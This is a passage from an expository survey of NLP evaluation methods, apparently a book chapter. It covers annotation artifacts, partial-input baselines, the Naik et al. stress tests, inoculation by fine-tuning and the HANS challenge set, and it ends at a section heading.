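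Researchers now apply the same idea to other tasks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It describes moving a cue within the record of a run while leaving the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

The failure of a partial-input baseline is just as easy to misread. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built versions of SNLI with obvious patterns that no partial-input model could find. In one version, they put a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the pair determined the label. For example, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with D meant neutral and A with F meant contradiction. Each code word occurred equally often with every label, so either sentence alone gave no information about the label,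 but a model with both sentences could get every item right without understanding any of them.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% when given only the hypotheses and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise, solving about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the model saw only the word "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." It correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training captions are usually smiling. The noun alone doesn't establish that the boy is smiling, so this is still a shortcut, and a hypothesis-only test would have missed it.

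### When a correlation is spurious

Calling a word a shortcut assumes that people can tell misleading correlations from legitimate ones. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding no correlation between a single word and a label is legitimate. A film review containing "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues call a task a "competency problem" if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, each would be equally likely whichever word a text contained.

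They also explain why real data departs from this ideal. Imagine a writer who thinks of examples from a perfectly balanced source, but whenever "amazing" comes up in a negative review, the writer discards the example with probability *r*. For every positive example with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones survive, so the positive share is

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

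If the writer discards half the negative examples, two-thirds of those that remain are positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and makes the pattern easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of a label among *n* uses of a word and $p_0$ is the balanced share, 1/3 for SNLI. If 40% of a word's uses are in contradictions, *z* is 1.4 for 100 uses, which could easily be luck, but 14 for 10,000 uses, which could not.

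SNLI has far more artifacts by this test than the PMI lists suggest. They include ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which occur slightly too often in neutral hypotheses. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared the words most strongly tied to a label with those least tied to it. The strongly tied words raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

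Their analysis also implies that people repairing a dataset by hand should change the correct label in about half of their edits. If every edit reverses the label, the old correlations between words and labels may reverse too. Editing removed almost all of these correlations from a set of yes-or-no questions, where the label typically changed a little under half the time, but it brought no visible improvement in a set of film reviews, where the label always changed.

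Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive restaurant reviews. Replacing "pizza" with another food usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than many who use "amazing" as a criticism. Eisenstein argues that correlations like the one for "pizza", where changing the word would not change the label, are the most worth removing because they are the most likely to fail on new data.

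He also shows that a word can affect the label without predicting it. If exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones used negation, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" would predict the sentiment on its own, although changing either could reverse it. Such balance almost never occurs, so nearly every dataset would fail Gardner and colleagues' criterion. Someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations matter. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates features that are irrelevant to the label from those that help determine it, and argues that the relevant ones are more common in language tasks.

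The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. Their stricter rule suits a test of understanding, because a model can score well by using "amazing" without taking into account how the rest of the sentence changes its meaning. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for predicting which models will fail when the data changes.

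### Artifacts in data written by language models

Language models now write many datasets, and their text can also contain patterns that reveal the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. A BERT classifier trained on the hypotheses alone scored 96% on GPT-4's version, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written version.

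The models repeated themselves much more than the workers had. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Some giveaway words came from the instructions. For Mistral, these included "sitting" and "couch", which appear in the sample contradiction.

This pattern is visible only across thousands of examples, because the individual labels are usually correct. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. For example, a woman who is hiking isn't swimming in a pool, so it is correct to label that pair a contradiction.

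### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Many benchmarks for current models use multiple-choice questions, which can be tested in a similar way by showing a model only the answer options. The earlier baselines learned which clues to use from thousands of training examples, but a large language model can attempt this from a prompt. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models given only the options beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that models could often choose the correct answer on popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

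Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models on three benchmarks and found that all scored well above chance when given only the answer options, without the question. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason step by step before answering improved their options-only scores in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

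They also read 180 of the models' reasoning traces for ARC. In some, the model relied on superficial clues. Given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, one model chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. The engine was correct, but the hidden question was about exothermic reactions. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose wrongly. In other traces, the model ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it. These guessed questions matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model got the item right and 9% of the time when it got the item wrong.

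Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without the question isn't always a flaw, because ruling out false options takes knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test. But a written trace may not reflect how the model chose its answer, even though these traces passed several consistency checks. A model may also reconstruct a question because it was in the training data. The researchers could not rule this out, although the guesses never matched the original questions word for word.

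How researchers treat these successes affects what they conclude about a benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models are much more accurate on items they can also answer from the options alone. But when it considers how the models succeeded and flags only the items with shortcuts, accuracy is slightly lower on the flagged items than on the rest.

One remedy is to remove the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* has the tested model write its own answer and another model check it against the correct one. These checks agreed almost perfectly with human grading, and the rankings of several models changed significantly. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) keeps multiple choice but pools the options from several questions. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark, this lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 95.5% to 92.3% and the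 older Gemma 3 27B's from 80.8% to 66.9%. A larger pool also makes lucky guesses rarer and adds wrong answers to reject, so these drops don't measure shortcuts alone.

Repairing existing questions has proved difficult. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that neither filtering a set of legal questions nor rewriting their wrong options stopped models from answering correctly from the options alone. Given only the options, the same models scored no better than chance on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 22.8%, where guessing would give 25%, and 64.2% with the full questions. LEXam's options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements listed in the question and mean nothing without it. This prevents models from working out the answer from the options alone, but by Feng and colleagues' argument it can't rule out shortcuts in the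 statements themselves.

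## Naik et al.'s stress tests for natural language inference

A partial-input baseline can show that some of a dataset's answers are predictable from part of the input, but not which mistakes a model makes when it has both sentences. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues took 100 MultiNLI examples that a leading model had misclassified and looked for the cause of each error. They then wrote programs to generate thousands of new examples that tested six of these causes.

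### One hundred errors

The most common cause was word overlap, which accounted for 29% of the errors. When the hypothesis repeated many of the premise's words, the model tended to answer "entailment" even if the sentences were unrelated. When the two shared few words, it tended to answer "neutral". Another 13% involved negation, in which a word such as "no" or "not" apparently led the model to answer "contradiction". This fits Gururangan and colleagues' finding that the workers often used negation to write contradictions. Reasoning about numbers accounted for only 4%, and Naik and colleagues could not explain 26% of the errors.

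The other causes were still guesses. A misclassified example with "not" in it may also contain a rare word or an ambiguous pronoun, and any of these could have misled the model. To check a guess, researchers need many examples that differ from ordinary ones in only one way. A stress test is meant to provide them. The name comes from the practice of running a system beyond its normal capacity to find its weaknesses.

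The sizes of the stress tests do not reflect how common each type of error was in the original sample. The numerical reasoning test has thousands of items, although numerical reasoning caused few of the 100 errors, so a very low score on it is weak evidence of how often a model will fail on ordinary text. Naik and colleagues recommend the tests as a supplement to the usual MultiNLI evaluation.

### How the programs made the examples

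The six tests fall into three classes. Antonymy and numerical reasoning are competence tests, which check whether a model can make a particular kind of inference. Word overlap, negation and length mismatch are distraction tests, which check whether a model keeps its answer when a program adds irrelevant words. The spelling error test is a noise test. The copy of the data redistributed on Hugging Face as *stress_tests_nli* has about 1,560 antonymy items, 7,600 numerical items and 9,100 to 9,800 items for each of the other four tests.

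For the antonymy test, a program replaces one noun or adjective in a MultiNLI sentence with an antonym from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. The original and edited sentences form a new pair labeled "contradiction". In one pair, the premise is that a joint venture justifies itself by failure, and the hypothesis is that it justifies itself by success.

Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always produce a contradiction. For example, "Some old men were dancing" and "Some young men were dancing" can both be true. The program can also pick an antonym for the wrong sense of a word. When people checked the labels, they agreed with them 86% of the time, so a model could get a perfect score on this test only by giving some answers that people reject.

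MultiNLI has few sentences about quantities, so the numerical test uses sentences from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra problems. To make an entailed hypothesis, the program changes the number in the premise and adds "more than" or "less than" so that the statement remains true. For example, in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, the premise that a company has 250 employees is paired with the hypothesis that it has less than 650 employees.

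For a contradiction, the program changes the number or adds a phrase, but not both. From the same premise, it could write that the company has 650 employees, or that it has less than 250. For a neutral pair, it swaps the two sentences of the entailed pair. A company with less than 650 employees may or may not have 250.

Agreement in the human check was 91% for these labels. Some items are still very odd, because algebra problems contain questions as well as statements. In one item from the Hugging Face copy, the premise is a question about how many seconds Sandy takes to run 700 metres, and the hypothesis is a question about how many seconds she takes to run more than 200 metres. The pair is labelled "entailment", though neither question can be true or false.

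The distraction tests reuse MultiNLI pairs and add a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts are. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true" in the same place. The length mismatch test adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise.

None of these additions can change the correct label. If *h* is the hypothesis and ⊤ stands for any tautology, then

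$$h \land \top \equiv h$$

The left side is true exactly when *h* is true, because the second half can never make it false. So whether the premise entailed, contradicted or was neutral toward the old hypothesis, it has the same relation to the new one. The same reasoning applies to the premise in the length mismatch test. A model that answered the original pair correctly should therefore give the same answer to the new pair.

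For the noise test, a program misspells one randomly chosen word in the hypothesis. It either swaps two neighbouring letters or replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, as in "ordets" for "orders". People can usually understand the sentence despite the error, but this isn't guaranteed, because changing a single letter can produce a different word.

### The scores

Naik and colleagues tested six sentence encoders, models that convert each sentence in a pair into a fixed-length list of numbers and then predict the label from the two lists. The table lists four of the models by their makers. The other two are simple baselines: a BiLSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions, and CBOW, which combines the words but ignores their order. The figures are percentages correct on the kinds of text in MultiNLI's training set, except for the numerical test, which does not use MultiNLI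 text.

| Model | MultiNLI | Antonymy | Numerical | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Chen et al. | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Balazs et al. | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| Conneau et al. | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
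| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

Every model did worse on every stress test than on MultiNLI, and the best model on MultiNLI was the worst on four of the six tests. Nie and Bansal's encoder lost 23 points when one word was misspelt, while CBOW, which was 11 points behind it on ordinary examples, lost only three. The noise test therefore exposed a weakness in particular models more than one common to all.

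The antonymy scores are the most informative about shortcuts. Five of the six models scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, so their errors were systematic. The two sentences in each pair differ by only one word, so a model that treats high word overlap as a sign of entailment would get almost all the pairs wrong. Disagreement over the labels can't explain such low scores, because people accepted most of the labels.

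Every item in this test has the same label, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%. A low score is good evidence that a model can't recognise these antonyms, but a high score could mean only that the model has become more likely to answer "contradiction" when two sentences are similar.

Scores on the numerical test were also no better than guessing, at or below 31.3%, but they are harder to interpret because the models may have failed to compare the numbers, misread the strange sentences, or both.

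### What the negation test measured

The negation test was meant to exploit the association between "not" and contradiction, so that models would wrongly answer "contradiction" more often. Most of the additional errors were instead "neutral" answers. Naik and colleagues concluded that the added words mattered mainly because they reduced the overlap between premise and hypothesis, which made the two sentences look unrelated.

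Two columns in the table support this. The tautology in the word overlap test contains no negation, but it lowered the score of Nie and Bansal's encoder by 27 points, compared with 35 for the version with "not". For all six models, the drop on the word overlap test was at least half as large as the drop on the negation test. The negation test lowered scores by a further 3 to 10 points, but its tautology also has an extra word and contains "false", so this difference isn't clearly an effect of "not".

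The errors suggested a different shortcut from the suspected one. Anyone who looked only at the 39.5% would have missed this and concluded that the test had confirmed the original suspicion.

The overlap explanation doesn't easily fit one result for XLNet, a larger model from 2019. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 18 points when the hypothesis ended in "and true is true", but rose again as the phrase was repeated, almost reaching its ordinary level after five repetitions. More repetitions make the hypothesis less like the premise, so if low overlap were the whole problem, accuracy should have kept falling. Repetition may have helped the model recognise the phrase as padding, although the experiment doesn't establish that.

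On these tests, RoBERTa, another model in the same study, mainly mislabeled neutral pairs as "entailment", whereas BERT and XLNet mainly mislabeled entailed pairs as "neutral". The same added phrase can therefore cause different errors in different models. Later models did far better on antonymy and length mismatch but still had trouble with the negation test.

The word overlap test also covers only half of the problem that Naik and colleagues found in the 100 errors. Adding a phrase to the hypothesis reduces overlap, so the test can catch models that take low overlap as a sign of neutrality, but not those that take high overlap as a sign of entailment. HANS, a challenge set from the following year, tests for the latter by building false hypotheses entirely from the premise's words.

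### Learning to ignore one phrase

Since MultiNLI contains few sentences ending in "and true is true", the models may have failed simply because they had never seen anything like it. Naik and colleagues tried training on examples that contained a tautology. Performance improved with that tautology but fell sharply with a new one.

Jia and Liang had seen a similar result with retrained reading comprehension models, which did badly when the misleading sentence moved to the start of the paragraph. In both cases, the model learned something from training about how the test was built. If a model had learned that tautologies add nothing, its performance would not depend on which one appeared.

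### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model can fail a challenge set because its training data lacked the relevant examples, or because that type of model can't learn what the examples require. To tell these causes apart, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed taking a model already trained on the original task and training it a little further on examples from the challenge set. The name compares this to giving a patient a small dose of a pathogen.

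The method requires an original dataset and a challenge dataset, each with a training part and a test part. The researchers first record the gap between the model's scores on the two test sets. Then they fine-tune the model on at most 1,000 challenge examples and test it again on both. They stop training when accuracy on a separate set of original examples has not improved for five passes through the data. This avoids using more of the challenge data to decide when to stop, and it checks that the model hasn't completely forgotten the original task.

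Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

1. The gap closes, and the model does well on both test sets. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the failure did not reveal a weakness in that type of model.
2. Neither score changes. The model can't adapt even after seeing examples, so the weakness is in the model.
3. The score on the original test falls, whether or not the challenge score improves. Something in the challenge data conflicts with the original data, such as a different balance of labels or an artifact that only one of the datasets contains.

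A model might also close only part of the gap, which would suggest that both the data and the model contributed to it.

They applied the method to five of the stress tests, using two networks trained on MultiNLI. These were ESIM and the decomposable attention model, which matches words across the two sentences. They left out the antonymy test because its items all have the same label, so a model fine-tuned on them would just learn to give that label. They also tested two reading comprehension models, BiDAF and QANet, on the version of Adversarial SQuAD that is the same for every model.

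| Test | Gap on the challenge set | Score on the original task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Almost disappears | Stays high | 1 |
| Negation | Almost disappears | Stays high | 1 |
| Spelling errors | Changes little | Changes little | 2 |
| Length mismatch | Changes little | Changes little | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | Disappears | Falls substantially | 3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Shrinks by about 60% | Falls | 3 |

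For word overlap and negation, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to close more than 90% of the gap. That is less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set. Liu and colleagues concluded that these two tests exposed easily repaired holes in the training data and did not show that the models were unable to handle sentence meaning.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second half is weaker because every fine-tuning example ended in the same phrase as the test items. A model can close the gap by learning to disregard that one phrase, and Naik and colleagues' experiment with a new tautology suggests that models do this. Outcome 1 shows that the original failure was easy to fix on the same kind of test. Liu and colleagues would have needed a third test with different tautologies to show that the model had learned the general principle.

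The spelling result has the reverse problem. Fine-tuning didn't help, even when Liu and colleagues gave ESIM an extra component that reads words letter by letter. They took this as a sign that the weakness goes beyond how the model represents individual words. But the misspellings have no fixed phrase in common. A model learns almost nothing about "athleet" from an example with "ordets", so 1,000 examples may be too few. Whatever the model's abilities, inoculation is likely to work faster on tests whose items all follow one pattern than on varied ones.

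For each number of examples, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model, and reported the one with the best challenge score. This favored the model, which makes its failures to adapt more convincing. Even the best learning rate did not close the gap on spelling.

Before inoculation, ESIM lost only 2.5 points on the length mismatch test, while the six sentence encoders lost between 10 and 26. ESIM and decomposable attention were not among those six, so their inoculation results do not directly explain why the encoders failed.

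### When the original score falls

Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 Adversarial SQuAD examples closed more than 60% of its gap, but its score on ordinary questions fell by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to ignore the last sentence, as Jia and Liang's retrained model apparently had. Such a model would do worse on ordinary passages with the answer at the end.

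The loss may also come from inoculation itself, which continues training on challenge examples alone. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on ordinary and altered passages together, its score on ordinary passages fell by less than a point. They used far more examples and a somewhat different version of the test, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that BiDAF could largely handle both kinds of passage when trained on both. A drop after inoculation therefore doesn't prove that the two datasets are incompatible.

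Later researchers have interpreted the third outcome differently. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to inference from tables. RoBERTa improved on the altered examples but got worse on the original tests, possibly because it was exploiting artifacts present in one dataset but not the other. The paper treats this as a failing of the model, which ought to handle both kinds of example after fine-tuning. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) instead interprets a fall in the original score as a sign that the model has overfitted to the new examples. Fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new examples would help decide between these interpretations, because a model that then did well on both would have shown that it can handle both.

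Chen and Tanrikulu point out that the original work gave only limited attention to question answering. They also use inoculation to improve a model rather than to diagnose it. Their goal is a higher challenge score, whereas a diagnosis must also consider how the model achieved it. The numerical test is the clearest example of why this matters.

### Three rules for the numerical test

ESIM closed the whole gap on the numerical test after 100 examples, and decomposable attention did so after 750. Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn to reason about quantities so quickly, so they looked for a pattern in the data. They found that three rules based only on where "more than" or "less than" appears label about 82% of the items correctly.

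As Liu and colleagues state them, the rules label a pair "contradiction" if neither sentence contains one of the phrases, "neutral" if the hypothesis contains one, and "entailment" if only the premise does. The last two labels are reversed for the data that Naik and colleagues describe. Their program puts the phrase in the hypothesis to make an entailment, then swaps the sentences to make a neutral pair, which leaves the phrase in the premise. The rows on Hugging Face follow that pattern, and so does the example that Liu and colleagues print, in which Tim has 350 pounds of cement in the premise and less than 750 in the hypothesis. That pair is an entailment, but their second rule would label it neutral.

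The counts in their appendix make sense once "premise" and "hypothesis" are swapped in the rules. The table gives the corrected rules, applied in order to all 7,596 items.

| Rule | Items it applies to | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence has the phrase: contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| The premise has it: neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only the hypothesis has it: entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |
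| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 |

The second rule correctly identifies all 2,532 neutral items, as it should if they are all swapped entailments. Its 132 mistakes are 66 entailments and 66 contradictions. This even split would follow if 66 of the original algebra sentences already contained "more than" or "less than", since the program made one entailment and one contradiction from each sentence. The third rule's mistakes are the 1,231 contradictions in which the program added a phrase without changing the number. The appendix has a misprint in one place, where it lists 2,446 correct answers for the third rule, but only 2,466 fits the total.

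The exchange doesn't affect the main finding, because the phrase's position reveals most of the labels whichever column holds it. The counts also imply that a model that saw only the hypothesis could label about two-thirds of the items correctly by answering "entailment" when the phrase is there and "neutral" when it isn't. The program left an artifact much like those that paid workers left in SNLI.

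The models that Naik and colleagues tested had trained only on MultiNLI, so they couldn't have learned this pattern or benefited from it. They really did fail on items that people could mostly answer. The pattern undermines high scores from models that have seen the test's examples. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that when fine-tuning quickly solves a challenge set but worsens performance on the original task, the set probably covers one narrow aspect of the phenomenon it is named after.

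The following year, three of the stress tests' creators reused the numerical test as a "sanity check" in *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), a larger collection of tests for quantitative reasoning. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 36.9% on the numerical test, barely above the 33.3% from always giving the same label. Ravichander and colleagues also built a program that extracts the quantities from each sentence and compares them explicitly. It scored 63.3%, well below the 82% that the three rules reach without comparing anything. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing from a score between 63% and 82% about whether a model can reason with numbers, unless they also knew what it had trained on.

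EQUATE includes a more direct check on real news text. Ravichander and colleagues took 218 entailed pairs and changed a number in each hypothesis, for example from 79 deaths to 80, which changed the label to "contradiction". The accuracy of GPT, an early OpenAI model and the best neural network in the study, fell from 72% on the unaltered data to 51%, while that of their number-comparing program rose from 75% to 98%. The edits keep the sentences natural, but every edited pair again has the same label.

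Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, considered using the numerical stress test for a new benchmark but rejected it for two reasons. All its neutral pairs were entailment pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped, and many premises contain several numbers, of which the program changes only one, so the meaning of the hypothesis is often unclear. In one item in the Hugging Face copy, the ratio of sheep to horses on a farm is "more than 2 to 7", which could be a claim about the ratio or about the number of sheep.

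Their own number-comparison items still include swapped entailments, but also include pairs in which the same phrases lead to other labels. For example, if the premise is that Rasik walked "not more than 20 m", the hypothesis that he walked 40 m is a contradiction, although the phrase is in the premise. They tested 49 openly available language models on more than 28,000 pairs about arithmetic, comparison and ways of writing numbers. Most models scored below 0.75 F1 on most of the arithmetic and comparison tasks. On comparison, small models fine-tuned for NLI could match much larger ones, and models specialised in mathematics did no better than the general models they were based on.

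## HANS: sentences on which three syntactic shortcuts give the wrong answer

The word overlap stress test can't catch models that take high overlap as a sign of entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that can catch them. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, and half of the hypotheses don't follow from their premises.

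### Three shortcuts

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models used three shortcuts, which they called heuristics. Each one answers "entailment" under a different condition.

| Shortcut | Condition for answering "entailment" | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
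| Subsequence | The hypothesis is a run of neighbouring words in the premise | The artist and the student called the judge → The student called the judge | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

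A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit, such as a phrase or clause. "The actor slept" is a constituent of its premise because it is a complete clause there. The words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent in their premise but don't form a constituent, because "the lawyer" is the object of "near" and it is the senator who danced.

Every constituent of the premise is a run of neighbouring words, and every such run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the overlap shortcut will therefore also make the errors that the other two shortcuts cause.

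When they apply, all three shortcuts usually give the right answer on MultiNLI's training pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so a model that used it would be right on about 89% of those pairs. The counts were 1,274 against 72 for the subsequence shortcut and 1,004 against 58 for the constituent shortcut.

Even the 261 contrary pairs may do little to keep a model from learning the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the first shortcut everywhere else.

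Together, these pairs make up only 0.6% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, so a shortcut that applied only when the overlap was complete could hardly affect a model's benchmark score. Models more plausibly learned to answer "entailment" more often as the overlap increased, which would fit the errors Naik and colleagues found. HANS tests this tendency at its extreme, where the overlap is complete.

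### Building the sentences

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each of the 30 templates 1,000 times. For example, one template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produced "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

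The program kept the three groups of items separate, so no hypothesis in the subsequence group is a constituent of its premise, and none in the overlap group appears as an unbroken run of words in its premise.

McCoy and colleagues also controlled for plausibility. A model could reject "The book read the student" because books can't read, without using the syntax of the premise. They therefore chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of any of the verbs, such as doctors, lawyers and actors who see or help each other.

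McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in every construction that the test item requires. They thought it arguably unfair to test a model on a construction it had never encountered. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only determine this if it has learned that a clause can follow "believed".

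HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because neutral pairs and contradictions were often hard to tell apart. For example, if "the actor was helped by the judge", the actor may also have helped the judge, but most readers would assume the actor did not. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

### Scores far below chance

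McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen trained four models on MultiNLI. The decomposable attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in order, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical analysis supplied with the sentence. The fourth is the smaller version of BERT. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
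|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing between the two labels would give 50% accuracy. These models were almost always right when the answer was "entailment" and almost always wrong when it wasn't, as expected if they were using the shortcuts. Unfamiliar words or awkward sentences could lower accuracy in general, but they don't readily explain why nearly all the errors were wrong answers of "entailment".

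The overall HANS score doesn't show this pattern. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, the same as random guessing, so researchers have to report accuracy separately for the entailment and non-entailment examples.

Even the separate scores from HANS can't show that overlap caused a model's answers, because every item has complete overlap. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence would get the same scores. Ruling this out requires changing the overlap and checking whether the answer changes, which later researchers did.

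BERT's accuracy varied within each group. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It scored 39% on non-entailed sentences with "and", such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which doesn't entail "The presidents saw the tourists". But it was also less accurate than usual on the entailed sentences with "and", at 77%, so part of the 39% came from BERT answering "entailment" less often when a sentence contained "and".

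McCoy and colleagues tested people on a sample of the items. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%, and 95 paid workers averaged 76%. The 76% may overstate the average worker's accuracy, because it excludes 105 others who got an easy control question wrong. HANS was harder for the workers than MultiNLI, on which an earlier study had measured 92% for the same kind of worker.

The workers' accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, 75% on entailed items and 77% on non-entailed items. Some of the sentences are hard to read, but people's mistakes didn't lean towards "entailment" as the models' did.

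### Training on most of the templates

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT and ESIM rose to about 100% on every part of HANS without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. SPINN scored 90% or above. Decomposable attention reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap items, many of which a model can't solve without word order.

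The models could have achieved this by memorising the 30 templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues retrained each model five times, leaving out six templates each time, and tested it on those six. The table gives some of BERT's results. "Before" means training on MultiNLI alone, and "after" means training on MultiNLI and the other templates.

| Templates left out | Entailed, before | Entailed, after | Not entailed, before | Not entailed, after |
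|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added phrases, such as "behind the manager" | 100 | 100 | 25 | 97 |
| Opening adverbs, such as "certainly" or "probably" | 100 | 96 | 8 | 84 |
| Clauses after words such as "because" or "unless" | 100 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Passives | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BERT handled the first two rows well. It had learned from other templates not to treat every clause in a premise as entailed, and it could apply this to adverbs while still distinguishing "certainly" from "probably".

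In the third row, BERT went from accepting almost every clause of this type to rejecting almost every one, including those that do follow, such as "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors". The last column alone therefore makes the result look better than it is.

McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed and non-entailed passive templates in separate training runs. BERT failed on whichever template was missing and did not work out who had done what to whom in either case. When it had seen only non-entailed passives, it apparently learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". When it had seen only entailed ones, it labeled passives with the roles reversed as entailed.

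McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparative sentences from outside HANS, such as one saying that one animal is not more nasty than another. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The researchers suggest that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

### Whether the data or the model is at fault

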